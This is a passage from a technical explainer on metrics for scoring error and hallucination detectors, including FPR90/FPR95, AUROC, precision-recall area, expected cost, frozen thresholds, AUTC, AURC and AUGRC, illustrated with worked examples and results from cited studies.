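| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2% | 79.6% | 86.3% |

CRV beat the other scores on every task, but only its false-positive rate on arithmetic is far below the 95 percent that random scores would give. To catch 95 percent of the faulty steps on the other two tasks, it would have to flag about four fifths of the correct steps, which is hard to tell from an AUROC of 75.9 percent. Zhao and colleagues use CRV to study how reasoning fails inside the model and don't propose it as a practical checker, because it takes too much computation.

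Which of the other scores was best on arithmetic also depended on whether they were compared by AUROC or FPR95. Energy, a score calculated from the model's raw outputs, had the highest AUROC, at 76.5 percent, but its FPR95 was 73.9 percent. CoE-C, which measures how the hidden states change from layer to layer, had the lowest FPR95, at 63.3 percent, with an AUROC of 69.4 percent.

### Where 90 and 95 come from

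The metric appears to have come from computer vision, where researchers used it to score programs that match local image patches. The task is to decide whether two small crops from different photographs show the same physical point. The positives are the matching pairs, and the false-positive rate at 95 percent recall is the share of non-matching pairs that the program accepts when it finds 95 percent of the matches.

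In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) cite two 2016 papers from this line of work among their sources for the metric. By then it was already used to score detectors of unfamiliar images. They write it as FPRN, where N is the required recall, and count unfamiliar inputs as positives.

"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" reports the false-positive rate at 95 percent recall (FPR95) for images and at 90 percent recall (FPR90) for text. Its method fine-tunes a classifier on a large collection of unrelated images or sentences so that the classifier becomes less confident about unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reduced FPR95 from 34.9 to 9.5 percent. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, it reduced FPR90 from 42.4 to 4.9 percent. The image and text figures aren't directly comparable, because a detector's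 FPR95 is always at least as high as its FPR90 on the same data.

Hendrycks and colleagues want a strict threshold because it allows clear comparisons among strong detectors, and because catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms can be valuable in practice. Both reasons apply equally well to 90 and 95 percent, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no reason for choosing one over the other when they define the metric. Gorbett and Blanchard's only stated reason for using 95 percent is that past papers did. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe 95 percent as the typical choice and mention that 80 percent is also used.

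The choice of 90 percent recall looks like a convention, but it has a large effect on the result. The false-positive rate for the list of 30 is 0.15 at 80 percent recall, 0.35 at 90 and 0.60 at 95. An operator who knows how much harm a missed error does should use that to choose the recall. Without that information, a small test set is one reason to prefer 90 to 95. With 100 errors, the eleventh least suspicious error determines FPR90 and the sixth determines FPR95, so a few odd errors can more easily distort FPR95.

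### How FPR90 relates to AUROC

A simple model gives the FPR90 to expect from a given AUROC. Suppose the suspicion scores of good predictions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of bad predictions are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The difference between a random bad score and a random good one is also normal, with mean μ and variance 1 + σ². AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

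AUROC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)).

For 90 percent recall, the threshold has to be 1.28 standard deviations below the mean of the bad scores, at μ − 1.28σ. The share of good scores above that threshold is

FPR90 = Φ(1.28σ − μ).

Solving the first equation for μ and substituting it into the second gives

FPR90 = Φ(1.28σ − √(1 + σ²) × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)).

For FPR95, 1.64 replaces 1.28. If both groups have the same spread (σ = 1), the results are:

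| AUROC | FPR90 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Under this model, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 flags 30 percent of the good predictions when it catches 90 percent of the bad ones. In the test set of 1,000, that means 270 false alarms. Raising the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 halves FPR90. For the list of 30, where the AUROC is 0.88, the formula gives an FPR90 of 0.35, which happens to equal the actual value.

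The formula also comes fairly close to the text results for Outlier Exposure:

| Dataset and detector | AUROC | Reported FPR90 | FPR90 from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, baseline | 0.827 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| TREC questions, baseline | 0.821 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| SST film reviews, baseline | 0.616 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 20 Newsgroups, Outlier Exposure | 0.977 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| TREC questions, Outlier Exposure | 0.993 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
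| SST film reviews, Outlier Exposure | 0.893 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The formula is off by at most six percentage points, but its errors all go in the same direction. The reported values are averages over several sets of unfamiliar text, so they're only a rough test of a formula for a single pair of distributions.

The relation changes when the groups have different spreads. At an AUROC of 0.90, the model gives:

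| Spread of bad scores relative to good ones | FPR90 | FPR95 | Rate at 90% with right predictions as positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Equal | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Twice | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.21 |

When the bad scores are widely spread, some errors score as low as many good predictions, and the threshold has to be much lower to catch them. These errors matter even more at 95 percent recall, where the false-positive rate ranges from 0.27 to 0.66 for the same AUROC. The last column has the reverse order because a wide spread also gives many errors scores far above those of the good predictions, so the detector still catches them under a strict limit on false alarms. The two conventions are certain to agree only when the spreads are equal.

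A change to a real model can therefore worsen AUROC while improving FPR95. Zhu and colleagues tested mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. With the ResNet110 network on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered AUROC from 90.8 to 86.9 percent. If the two groups of scores had equal spreads, a drop of that size should raise FPR95 from about 41 to 52 percent. The reported FPR95 instead fell from 45.0 to 41.2 percent, which is an improvement. The same happened on the three other networks in their main CIFAR-10 comparison, although FPR95 improved by only 0.3 points on DenseNet.

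A change to a model or detector can improve one metric while leaving the other almost unchanged or making it worse. In *SURE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) averaged a ResNet-18 network's weights during training, which raised its AUROC on the 100-class image set CIFAR-100 from 87.0 to 88.6 percent. FPR95 fell only from 60.7 to 60.4 percent, less than the standard deviation across their three runs. Zhao and colleagues gave the interpretable parts of CRV additional training on chat data. On logic expressions, this lowered FPR95 from 79.2 to 66.8 percent but barely changed AUROC, which rose from 75.9 to 76.0 percent. The test set had only about 50 faulty steps of this kind, so a few of them may account for the whole improvement. On GSM8K, the same training raised AUROC by almost two points but made FPR95 worse by almost four.

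### The missed tenth and the rest of the curve

FPR90 doesn't depend on where the last tenth of the errors rank, as long as they stay below the threshold. The tenth error in the list of 30 ranks above eight right predictions. If it moved to the bottom, AUROC would fall from 0.88 to 0.84 and FPR95 would rise from 0.60 to 1.00, but FPR90 would stay at 0.35.

The 10 percent of errors that a detector misses aren't necessarily a random sample. They're the ones it scores as least suspicious, and they may have something in common. Semantic entropy, for example, misses mistakes that a model repeats on every try. Users might find such consistent mistakes especially convincing, but FPR90 gives them the same weight as any other miss.

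The order of the predictions above the threshold doesn't matter either, provided the error that sets the threshold stays where it is. These two lists both have an FPR90 of 0.35:

- 8W 7R 2W 13R
- 7R 9W 13R 1W

The first detector has an AUROC of 0.93 and the second has an AUROC of 0.585. A reviewer who can check only eight predictions would find eight errors with the first detector and one with the second.

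Conversely, an AUROC near 0.90 puts almost no limit on FPR90. Suppose a detector ranks 90 of the 100 errors in the test set of 1,000 above all 900 good predictions, and the other ten below them. Its AUROC is 0.90 and its FPR90 is 0. If one more error moves to the bottom group, AUROC falls only to 0.89, but flagging 90 errors now means flagging all 900 good predictions too, so FPR90 rises to 1.

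## What the two numbers leave out when a detector is used

AUROC and FPR90 stay the same when errors become rarer, as long as the score distributions within each class stay the same, but the reviewer has to check more predictions for each error found. In the test set of 1,000 predictions, 100 of which are wrong, a detector with an FPR90 of 0.30 catches 90 errors and raises 270 false alarms. The reviewer has to check 360 predictions, or four for each error found, and precision is 25 percent. If only 10 of the 1,000 predictions were wrong, the same detector would catch nine errors and raise 297 false alarms. The reviewer would then check 34 predictions for each error found, and precision would be about 3 percent.

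### From rates to workload

Let π be the error rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Then

share of predictions flagged = πR + (1 − π)F

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

When π is small, nearly all flags are false alarms. To bring precision back to 25 percent at an error rate of 1 percent, the detector would need an FPR90 of about 0.027. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that when there are many good cases, many false alarms may raise the false-positive rate only slightly.

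The workload is easier to picture when the false-positive rate is converted into false alarms per hour. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) does this for surveillance video at 10 frames per second, with the threshold set to catch 90 percent of anomalous frames. Detectors built from normal footage of the dataset they were tested on had an average AUROC of 0.704 and a median of 26,406 false alarms per hour. An hour has 36,000 frames, so if all of them are normal, the FPR90 is about 0.73. On footage from other datasets, the average AUROC was 0.499 and the median was 32,456 false alarms per hour, about what random scores would give. A guard would probably treat a run of flagged frames as one alarm, so these counts exaggerate the number of interruptions, but a system that flags about three quarters of normal frames is useless however the alarms are grouped.

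An operator can sometimes avoid most of the checking by accepting a few more misses. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of unsupported claims on 1,161 genuine peer reviews, 20 of which contained such claims. One detector found all 20 at a false-positive rate of 22.1 percent, which leaves 272 reviews to check. Another found 17 of the 20 (85 percent) at a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent, or about three false alarms. Using the first detector instead of the second to find the last three reviews takes about 250 extra checks. FPR90 does not reflect the second detector's performance at this operating point, because its recall there is below 90 percent.

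When a person has time to check only a fixed number of predictions, a detector's usefulness depends on how many errors are among the predictions it ranks as most suspicious. In *PremiseCheck* (2026), a study of fact-checking for peer reviews, 4.8 percent of comments contained a factual error. Among the 5 percent of comments that the PremiseCheck system ranked as most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random sample, so roughly 10 to 14 percent of those comments contained one. Asking GPT-5.5 for a holistic judgement did little better than random at the same cut-off, although its AUROC was similar to PremiseCheck's. An area chair who read the three comments on each paper that PremiseCheck ranked as most suspicious would find an error in 40 percent of the papers that had one, compared with 29 percent using GPT-5.5's ranking.

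### The precision-recall curve

The usual remedy is the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which they estimate by averaging the precision at each bad prediction in the ranked list. In the list of 30, precision is 1 at each of the first five bad predictions, then 6/7, 7/8, 8/11, 9/16 and 10/22, for an average of 0.85.

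If every good prediction appeared ten times, AUROC would stay at 0.88, but the precision-recall area would fall to 0.62. Its chance level would also fall, from 0.33 to 0.05, because the precision of random flags equals the error rate. Precision-recall areas from test sets with different error rates therefore aren't comparable.

The error rate also sets a minimum precision at a given recall, which can be used to check published figures. Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, reports precision at 90 percent recall for several hallucination detectors, including 18.7 percent for a simple entropy score on HaluEval, a dataset that pairs factual answers with hallucinated ones. If half of the test answers are hallucinated, a detector with 90 percent recall has a precision of at least 47 percent, even if it flags every factual answer, so either the test set wasn't balanced or the figure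 is wrong.

Many papers say that the precision-recall area is simply the better metric when one class is rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for example, calls it more informative than AUROC in highly imbalanced settings. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this with a theorem that puts the two areas in the same form. Let t be the suspicion score of a randomly chosen bad prediction, F(t) the false-positive rate at that threshold and Q(t) the share of all predictions flagged there. E stands for the average over bad predictions. Then

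AUROC = 1 − E[F(t)]

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × E[F(t)/Q(t)].

AUROC gives the false-positive rate equal weight at every bad prediction. The area under the precision-recall curve divides that rate by the share of predictions flagged so far, so false alarms near the top of the list count for more. In the list of 30, the detector has flagged 7 predictions when it reaches the sixth bad one and 22 when it reaches the tenth, so the precision-recall area gives the rate about three times as much weight at the sixth as at the tenth.

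AUROC and the precision-recall area respond differently when a detector improves. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a bad prediction ranked immediately below a good one, and prove that swapping any such pair raises AUROC by the same amount. In the list of 30, that amount is 1/200, or 0.005. The precision-recall area rises by 0.014 if the swap moves the sixth bad prediction up one place, but by only 0.002 if it moves the tenth.

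This emphasis on the top of the list helps when false alarms are serious and hurts when misses are. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area for tasks like choosing a few candidate molecules for costly experiments. They recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular application, and for uses such as early cancer screening, where the mistakes that matter most are lower in the list. These recommendations do not depend on how rare the positive class is.

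They also warn that choosing a detector by its precision-recall area may favour improvements on groups with higher error rates. For example, if a language model errs often on law and rarely on geography, the choice may favour improvements on law. Their proof assumes perfectly calibrated scores in the group where positives are rare. In experiments on four public datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates, and the predicted bias appeared where the rates differed more.

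Their search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that claimed the precision-recall area was better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only works that don't make it. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods that predict missing connections in networks, offers evidence of its own. It recommends the precision-recall area, or precision near the top of the list, on imbalanced test sets, because AUROC and the precision-recall area often ranked different methods best. But the theorem predicts such differences, and they can't show which ranking is right. An operator who wants to know the precision at a particular threshold can calculate it from the formula above, using the error rate expected in use.

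### What a miss and a false alarm cost

The workload alone can't determine whether 90 percent recall is a sensible target. Let M be the cost of missing an error rather than catching it, and A the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per prediction is

π(1 − R)M + (1 − π)FA.

Lowering the threshold slightly raises recall by ΔR and the false-positive rate by ΔF. This saves πΔR × M and costs (1 − π)ΔF × A, so it pays as long as

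ΔR/ΔF > ((1 − π)/π) × (A/M).

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. If the curve gets steadily flatter, as it does when the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the best operating point is where the two sides are equal.

With an AUROC of 0.90 in that model, the bad scores have a mean of 1.81 and 90 percent recall requires a threshold of 0.53. The slope there is the density of bad scores divided by the density of good scores, which is about 0.51. At an error rate of 10 percent, (1 − π)/π is 9, so 90 percent recall is best only if a miss is about 18 times as harmful as a false alarm. At an error rate of 1 percent, a miss has to be about 195 times as harmful.

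| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best recall and FPR at a 10% error rate | Best recall and FPR at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38%, 1.7% | 5%, 0.03% |
| 5 | 72%, 11% | 23%, 0.5% |
| 20 | 91%, 32% | 51%, 3.7% |
| 100 | 99%, 66% | 82%, 18% |

Using a detector at the wrong threshold can be worse than having no detector. Suppose a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does five. In the test set of 1,000, a threshold at 90 percent recall gives 10 misses and 270 false alarms, or 10 × 5 + 270 = 320 units of harm, compared with about 239 at the best threshold and 500 if nobody checks anything. If only ten of the 1,000 predictions were errors, the same threshold would give one miss and 297 false alarms, or 1 × 5 + 297 = 302 units, six times the 50 units from checking nothing. Even the best threshold would give about 44 units, so the detector would hardly be worth running.

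If the scores are calibrated, the operator can flag any prediction whose probability of being wrong is above A/(A + M), without finding the slope. This threshold is about 5 percent when a miss is 18 times as bad as a false alarm. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives a version of this rule that first adjusts the score to the error rate expected in use.

Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, recommend using expected cost to score every system that outputs a decision. They divide it by the expected cost of the best system that always makes the same decision, so a value of 1 means the detector adds nothing. In the example with 100 errors, the threshold at 90 percent recall has a normalized cost of 320/500 = 0.64. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), expected cost has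 been widely used in speech processing, including in evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. The formula can use the error rate expected in deployment, so the test set doesn't need examples added or removed to match it.

People who compare detectors in a paper often don't know the costs. Ferrer and colleagues suggest that the system should then output probabilities, which the evaluator can judge with a measure such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. That works for a score meant as a probability of error, but an entropy or a distance would first have to be converted to a probability. AUROC and points on the ROC curve are still reasonable ways to compare detectors by their raw scores, but the 90 in FPR90 isn't advice on where an operator should set the threshold.

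### The case for a low false-positive rate

Some researchers instead fix a low false-positive rate and report recall at that rate. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that recall at a false-positive rate of 1 percent can matter more than AUROC when monitoring is costly and the stakes are high. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) keeps AUROC as its main metric for lie detectors because it studies how language models represent lies internally. But it also says that a deployed lie detector needs a strict limit on false positives, since false accusations penalize honest behaviour.

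In the equal-spread model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 has a recall of 30 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. In the test set of 1,000, it would catch 30 of the 100 errors and raise nine false alarms. A second detector that ranks 30 errors at the top and scores everything else at random has an AUROC of only 0.65 and an FPR90 of 0.86. But its recall at a false-positive rate of 1 percent is 31 percent, so it is about as useful as the first detector to an operator with that limit.

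FPR90 can rank detectors in the opposite order from their recall at a low false-positive rate. Among the three normal models with an AUROC of 0.90, the one with widely spread bad scores had the worst FPR90. But at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, its recall is 61 percent, compared with 30 percent for the model with equal spreads and 4 percent for the one whose bad scores have half the spread of the good ones.

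A limit of 1 percent implies an assumption about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the equal-spread model, it is the best operating point if a miss is about 7.5 times as bad when 1 percent of predictions are wrong, or about 0.7 times as bad when 10 percent are wrong. So the limit suits rare errors that are moderately harmful to miss, and is a poor choice where a single miss could be disastrous.

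A low false-positive rate also doesn't guarantee that most flags are right. With ten errors in 1,000 predictions, the detector would catch three and raise about ten false alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for this reason and instead maximizes recall under a cap on the share of flags that are false alarms. The cap directly limits the reviewer's wasted work, but the threshold that meets it changes with the error rate.

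### When the scores shift

FPR90 uses a threshold chosen with the test set's labels, but an operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which predictions are wrong. Ferrer and colleagues consider AUROC and false-positive rates at a fixed miss rate inappropriate for systems that make decisions, because neither measures how well the threshold was chosen.

*The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a test result can be good even when the threshold is bad. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be the same on validation and test data even if the scores have shifted. Suppose an operator sets the equal-spread detector's threshold at 0.53 to catch 90 percent of errors on validation data. If every score on new data is 0.5 lower, AUROC is still 0.90 and FPR90 is still 0.30, but the fixed threshold now catches 78 percent of errors,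 with a false-positive rate of 15 percent. If every score is 0.5 higher, the detector catches 96 percent of errors but also flags 49 percent of good predictions.

Roberts and colleagues propose several additional scores to reveal such shifts. One is the average, over all thresholds, of the squared distance between the pair of sensitivity (recall) and specificity (1 minus the false-positive rate) on the validation data and the pair at the same threshold on the test data. They illustrate the scores with a made-up example, so their article doesn't show how often such shifts occur in practice.

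A threshold's recall can change greatly at a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two chest X-ray classifiers on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and used NIH images to tune a threshold for each medical finding. They then applied the thresholds to images from Stanford Hospital. For one classifier, recall fell from 42.4 to 0.8 percent for edema (one of 121 cases) and from 40.9 to 13.6 percent for an enlarged heart, although AUROC was above 0.82 for both findings. Recall rose for some other findings, so the direction of the change wasn't predictable. The classifiers' scores measure how likely a disease is, not how likely a prediction is to be wrong, but thresholds on suspicion scores can have the same problem.

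Their error detector also had trouble ranking predictions. One version combined the classifier's confidence with a measure of how much the classifier's visual explanation concentrated on the chest. More concentrated explanations went with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Vietnam, so adding the measure lowered the detector's AUROC in Vietnam by 0.023. A new threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change the order of the predictions.

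### Score separation and AUTC

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that a detector should leave a wide gap between the scores of the two classes, so that a slightly misplaced threshold does little harm. They study the detection of unfamiliar images, but the argument also applies to bad predictions. In their simulations, two detectors both have an AUROC of 100 percent, but one leaves a wide gap between the classes' scores and the other leaves almost no gap.

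Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose measuring the gap with the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1. They plot the false-positive rate and the miss rate against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves. A detector that scores every good prediction 0 and every bad one 1 has an AUTC of 0, and a random detector has 0.5. The two simulated detectors get 0.05 and 0.43.

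AUTC turns out to be a simple function of two averages. The area under the false-positive curve equals the mean score of the good predictions, and the area under the miss curve equals 1 minus the mean score of the bad ones. So

AUTC = (1 + mean good score − mean bad score) / 2.

The formula makes AUTC depend on the scale of the scores as well as their ranking. The badly calibrated detector from the first section gives every good prediction 0.001 and every bad one 0.002, so its AUTC is 0.4995, almost the same as a random detector's. Stretching its scores to run from 0 to 1 would lower its AUTC to 0 without improving any decision. AUTC can also rate a worse ranking above a perfect one. In the simulations, a detector with an AUROC of 85 percent has an AUTC of 0.32, which is better than the 0.43 of the perfect detector with nearly touching scores.

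Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to transformations of the scores, gives misses and false alarms equal weight, and rewards extreme scores even where calibrated ones would be more useful. They leave open whether better separation makes a detector more robust. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, has since used AUTC.

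Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, use the area between the recall and false-positive curves, which equals 1 − 2 × AUTC. Their bounded version averages the difference between recall and the false-positive rate over plausible thresholds only. The lower limit is somewhat above the median score of the normal samples, and the upper limit is where a model of the highest normal scores predicts a false-positive rate of about 1 percent. This excludes thresholds that nobody would use, and multiplying all the scores by the same factor no longer changes the result. Taking logarithms of the scores still does, because it changes the relative widths of different parts of the threshold range.

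### Fixing the threshold on separate data

A more direct remedy is to choose the threshold on separate data, leave it alone and report the recall and false-positive rate it achieves on the test set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues did this with ODIN, a detector of unfamiliar images based on softmax confidence, for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They tested it on three sets of unfamiliar images and set the threshold in three ways:

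| How they set the threshold | False-positive rate | Missed on Tiny ImageNet | Missed on LSUN | Missed on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each test set, to equalize the two rates | 4.7%, 4.4% and 18.5% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 18.5% |
| To flag 5% of familiar images | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| On CIFAR-100, to equalize the two rates | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |

ODIN seems to work well on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN with a threshold tailored to each test set, keeping both rates below 5 percent. No single threshold in the table does as well. The threshold from CIFAR-100 raises about four times as many false alarms on those two sets, and the one that limits false alarms to 5 percent misses half of the SVHN images.

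Some newer work on language and video models follows the same principle. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) uses 100 separate validation samples to set one threshold for each method, then keeps that threshold for every later test. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-written text, treats the performance at a threshold tuned on the test domain as an upper limit, and a threshold fixed on validation data as the realistic option.

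A report should include both the recall and the false-positive rate achieved at the frozen threshold. In the example where all scores fell by 0.5, the frozen threshold catches 78 of the 100 errors in the test set of 1,000 and raises 136 false alarms. The false-positive rate is about half the expected 30 percent, which would look like an improvement to anyone who didn't see that recall had fallen from 90 to 78 percent. If a miss counts 18 times as much as a false alarm, the total loss is 22 × 18 + 136 = 532 units, compared with 450 for the threshold that gives 90 percent recall on the test set. AUROC and FPR90 don't measure this 82-unit difference.

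The separate data also have to reflect a real change of setting. A validation set drawn at random from the same hospital as the test set shows whether the threshold still works for new patients there, but it wouldn't have revealed the sharp drop in recall for edema at Stanford.

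## Why AUROC can mislead when the underlying models differ

Different models make different errors, so their detectors have different positives to find, and a gap between the detectors' AUROC values may come from the models rather than the detectors. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), for example, two small language models each answered 200 trivia questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got 12 right and the Qwen model got five. A detector's AUROC therefore depends on how it ranks 12 correct answers against 188 wrong ones for Llama, and five against 195 for Qwen.

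### A more accurate model can have a lower AUROC

Suppose a developer improves the model behind the list of 30 predictions, and it now gets the five most suspicious ones right. The detector gives these five the lowest suspicion scores, so they move to the bottom of the list:

1R 2W 2R 1W 4R 1W 5R 1W 13R

Accuracy rises from 20/30 to 25/30, and the other 25 predictions stay in the same order. But AUROC falls from 0.88 to 101/125 = 0.81.

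Both lists have 24 wrongly ordered pairs. The five corrected errors had ranked above every right prediction, so none of them was in a wrongly ordered pair. Correcting them removes 100 correctly ordered pairs and adds only 25. AUROC falls because there are still 24 wrongly ordered pairs, but now out of 125 instead of 200. FPR90 also worsens, from 0.35 to 12/25 = 0.48, partly because the detector now has to catch all five remaining errors to reach 90 percent recall.

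However many predictions a reviewer checks, the new system never leaves more errors than the old one. After 11 checks, for example, the new system leaves one error and the old one leaves two. In the reverse case, a developer could raise the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 by making the model fail on five more inputs, as long as the failures are obvious.

Jaeger and colleagues also found a lower AUROC for the more accurate model when they trained two kinds of classifier to read photographs of house numbers. A small convolutional network was 96.1 percent accurate, and its maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 92.9 percent. A vision transformer, a larger network pretrained on other images, was 97.3 percent accurate, but its AUROC was 88.1 percent. They suggest that finding the transformer's errors may be harder because it makes fewer detectable ones.

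A high AUROC also can't make up for a model that is rarely right, because a detector can only select correct predictions that the model has already made. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small language models on the diagnosis of very rare diseases. The stated confidence of one model, Qwen-32B, had an AUROC of 0.90 on these diseases, but even the most accurate of the eight ranked the correct disease first in only 4.6 percent of cases. If a hospital accepts the most confident 10 percent of that model's diagnoses, at most 46 percent of the accepted ones can be right, even with a perfect detector. In general, if a model has accuracy p and the system accepts a share c of its predictions, at most a share p/c of the accepted predictions can be right.

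### Judging the model and the detector together

Many detectors change the model they check. Some require a different training loss. Others use Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the network's outputs over many runs with random units switched off. This average may favour a different class than a single run. Jaeger and colleagues object that each such detector creates its own test set. In their example, three hypothetical detectors give identical scores to the same images of apes and bears. The first has the highest AUROC, but only because training it together with the classifier caused additional errors.

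Jaeger and colleagues start from the purpose of the whole system, which is to avoid silent failures, meaning wrong predictions that the system accepts. A developer can reduce these by making the model err less or by catching more of its errors. A metric that measures only the second can therefore improve after a change that produces more silent failures overall. Reporting accuracy next to AUROC reveals the problem, but it doesn't establish how large a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other. Jaeger and colleagues want a single score that covers both the model's accuracy and the detection of its errors.

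### Coverage, selective risk and AURC

The score they chose comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that can abstain. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. If the detector flags the top 11 predictions in the original list of 30, coverage is 19/30, or 63 percent, and selective risk is 2/19, or 11 percent.

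The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the system accepts more predictions, starting with the least suspicious. The area under it, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages:

AURC = (1/n) × Σ (errors among the k least suspicious predictions) / k,

where n is the number of predictions and k runs from 1 to n. Lower is better. For the list of 30, AURC is 0.119, and after the five corrections it is 0.055. Unlike AUROC, it registers the improvement.

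Random scores give an AURC equal to the model's error rate on average, so the model's accuracy strongly affects the result. Jaeger and colleagues intend this, but it makes it harder to study the detector alone. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which compares signals of faulty reasoning in language models, warns against comparing AURC between models for this reason. It also found that an earlier paper hadn't stated which coverages its AURC included. That paper reported an AURC of 0.068 for a perfect ranking of its 300 problems, but the value would be about 0.01 if the area stopped at 73.7 percent coverage.

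Excess AURC is an attempt to remove the effect of accuracy. It subtracts the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same predictions would have, which in a large test set is

(1 − acc) + acc × ln(acc),

where acc is the accuracy. (The version printed by Jaeger and colleagues leaves out the 1 − acc.) The subtraction doesn't fully work. Random scores have an excess AURC of about 0.095 for a model with 90 percent accuracy and 0.049 for one with 95 percent, although the detector is equally useless in both cases.

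Some papers on language models plot the accuracy of the accepted answers instead of their risk, and call the area under that curve AURAC. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) reports it alongside accuracy and AUROC, which makes sense because pooling several models changes the answers as well as the scores.

### How the softmax baseline did

Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare 12 scores on convolutional networks and nine on vision transformers. They trained the classifiers on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. Some test images came from the same source as the training images, while others were corrupted, showed unfamiliar varieties of a known class, or belonged to new classes. Most results are averages over five training runs.

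None of the methods the study took from the literature beat the maximum softmax probability across the whole range of tests. With or without Monte Carlo dropout, this baseline was usually best or close to best, except on new classes, where scores designed for unfamiliar inputs often did better. There were other exceptions. On the tissue samples, a score from DeepGamblers, a method that trains the network to abstain, had an AURC of 0.0041, compared with 0.0101 for the plain baseline and 0.0069 for the baseline with dropout. The study is good evidence that no score is best everywhere, but it doesn't show that newer scores are never worth trying.

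The choice of metric affected earlier claims about how ConfidNet compares with dropout. ConfidNet, an additional network that estimates the probability the classifier assigned to the true class, had a higher AUROC than the dropout baseline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it had a lower (better) AURC on both datasets. The difference was very small on CIFAR-10 (0.0052 against 0.0053) and larger on CIFAR-100 (0.067 against 0.073).

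The study also found that when a classifier is very confident, the computer may round its softmax probability to exactly 1, which creates ties. At the usual 32-bit precision, this happened to 82 percent of the vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 85.9 percent at that precision and 94.9 percent at 64-bit precision. The convolutional network's AUROC was 93.7 percent at both, so rounding alone changed which model appeared to have the better detector.

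### The objection to AURC

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub, Bungert and colleagues agree that an evaluation should cover the model and the detector together, but now argue that AURC combines the two badly. Several of them, including Jaeger, had worked on the earlier study.

Selective risk is a sensible measure at one threshold, because a patient whose diagnosis the system has accepted wants to know how often accepted diagnoses are wrong. Averaging it over all coverages, as AURC does, is a problem because a single confident error raises selective risk throughout the low-coverage end of the curve. If the least suspicious prediction is wrong and the next nine are right, selective risk is 100 percent when the system accepts one prediction, 50 percent when it accepts two and 10 percent when it accepts ten.

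In the test set of 1,000, a perfect detector for a model with 100 errors has an AURC of 0.0052. If the detector instead ranks one of those errors as the least suspicious prediction, AURC more than doubles to 0.0126, while AUROC only falls from 1 to 0.99.

Traub and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers score came with higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than a dropout-based entropy score, but a worse AURC. The DeepGamblers classifier made 446 errors, and a few very confident ones caused most of the difference in AURC. The images it misclassified so confidently were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may have penalized the system for mistakes in the dataset.

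### AUGRC

Their alternative replaces selective risk with generalized risk, the share of all predictions that are both wrong and accepted. With the top 11 of the 30 predictions flagged, the generalized risk is 2/30, or 7 percent. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, AUGRC, averages this share over all coverages. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and lower is better.
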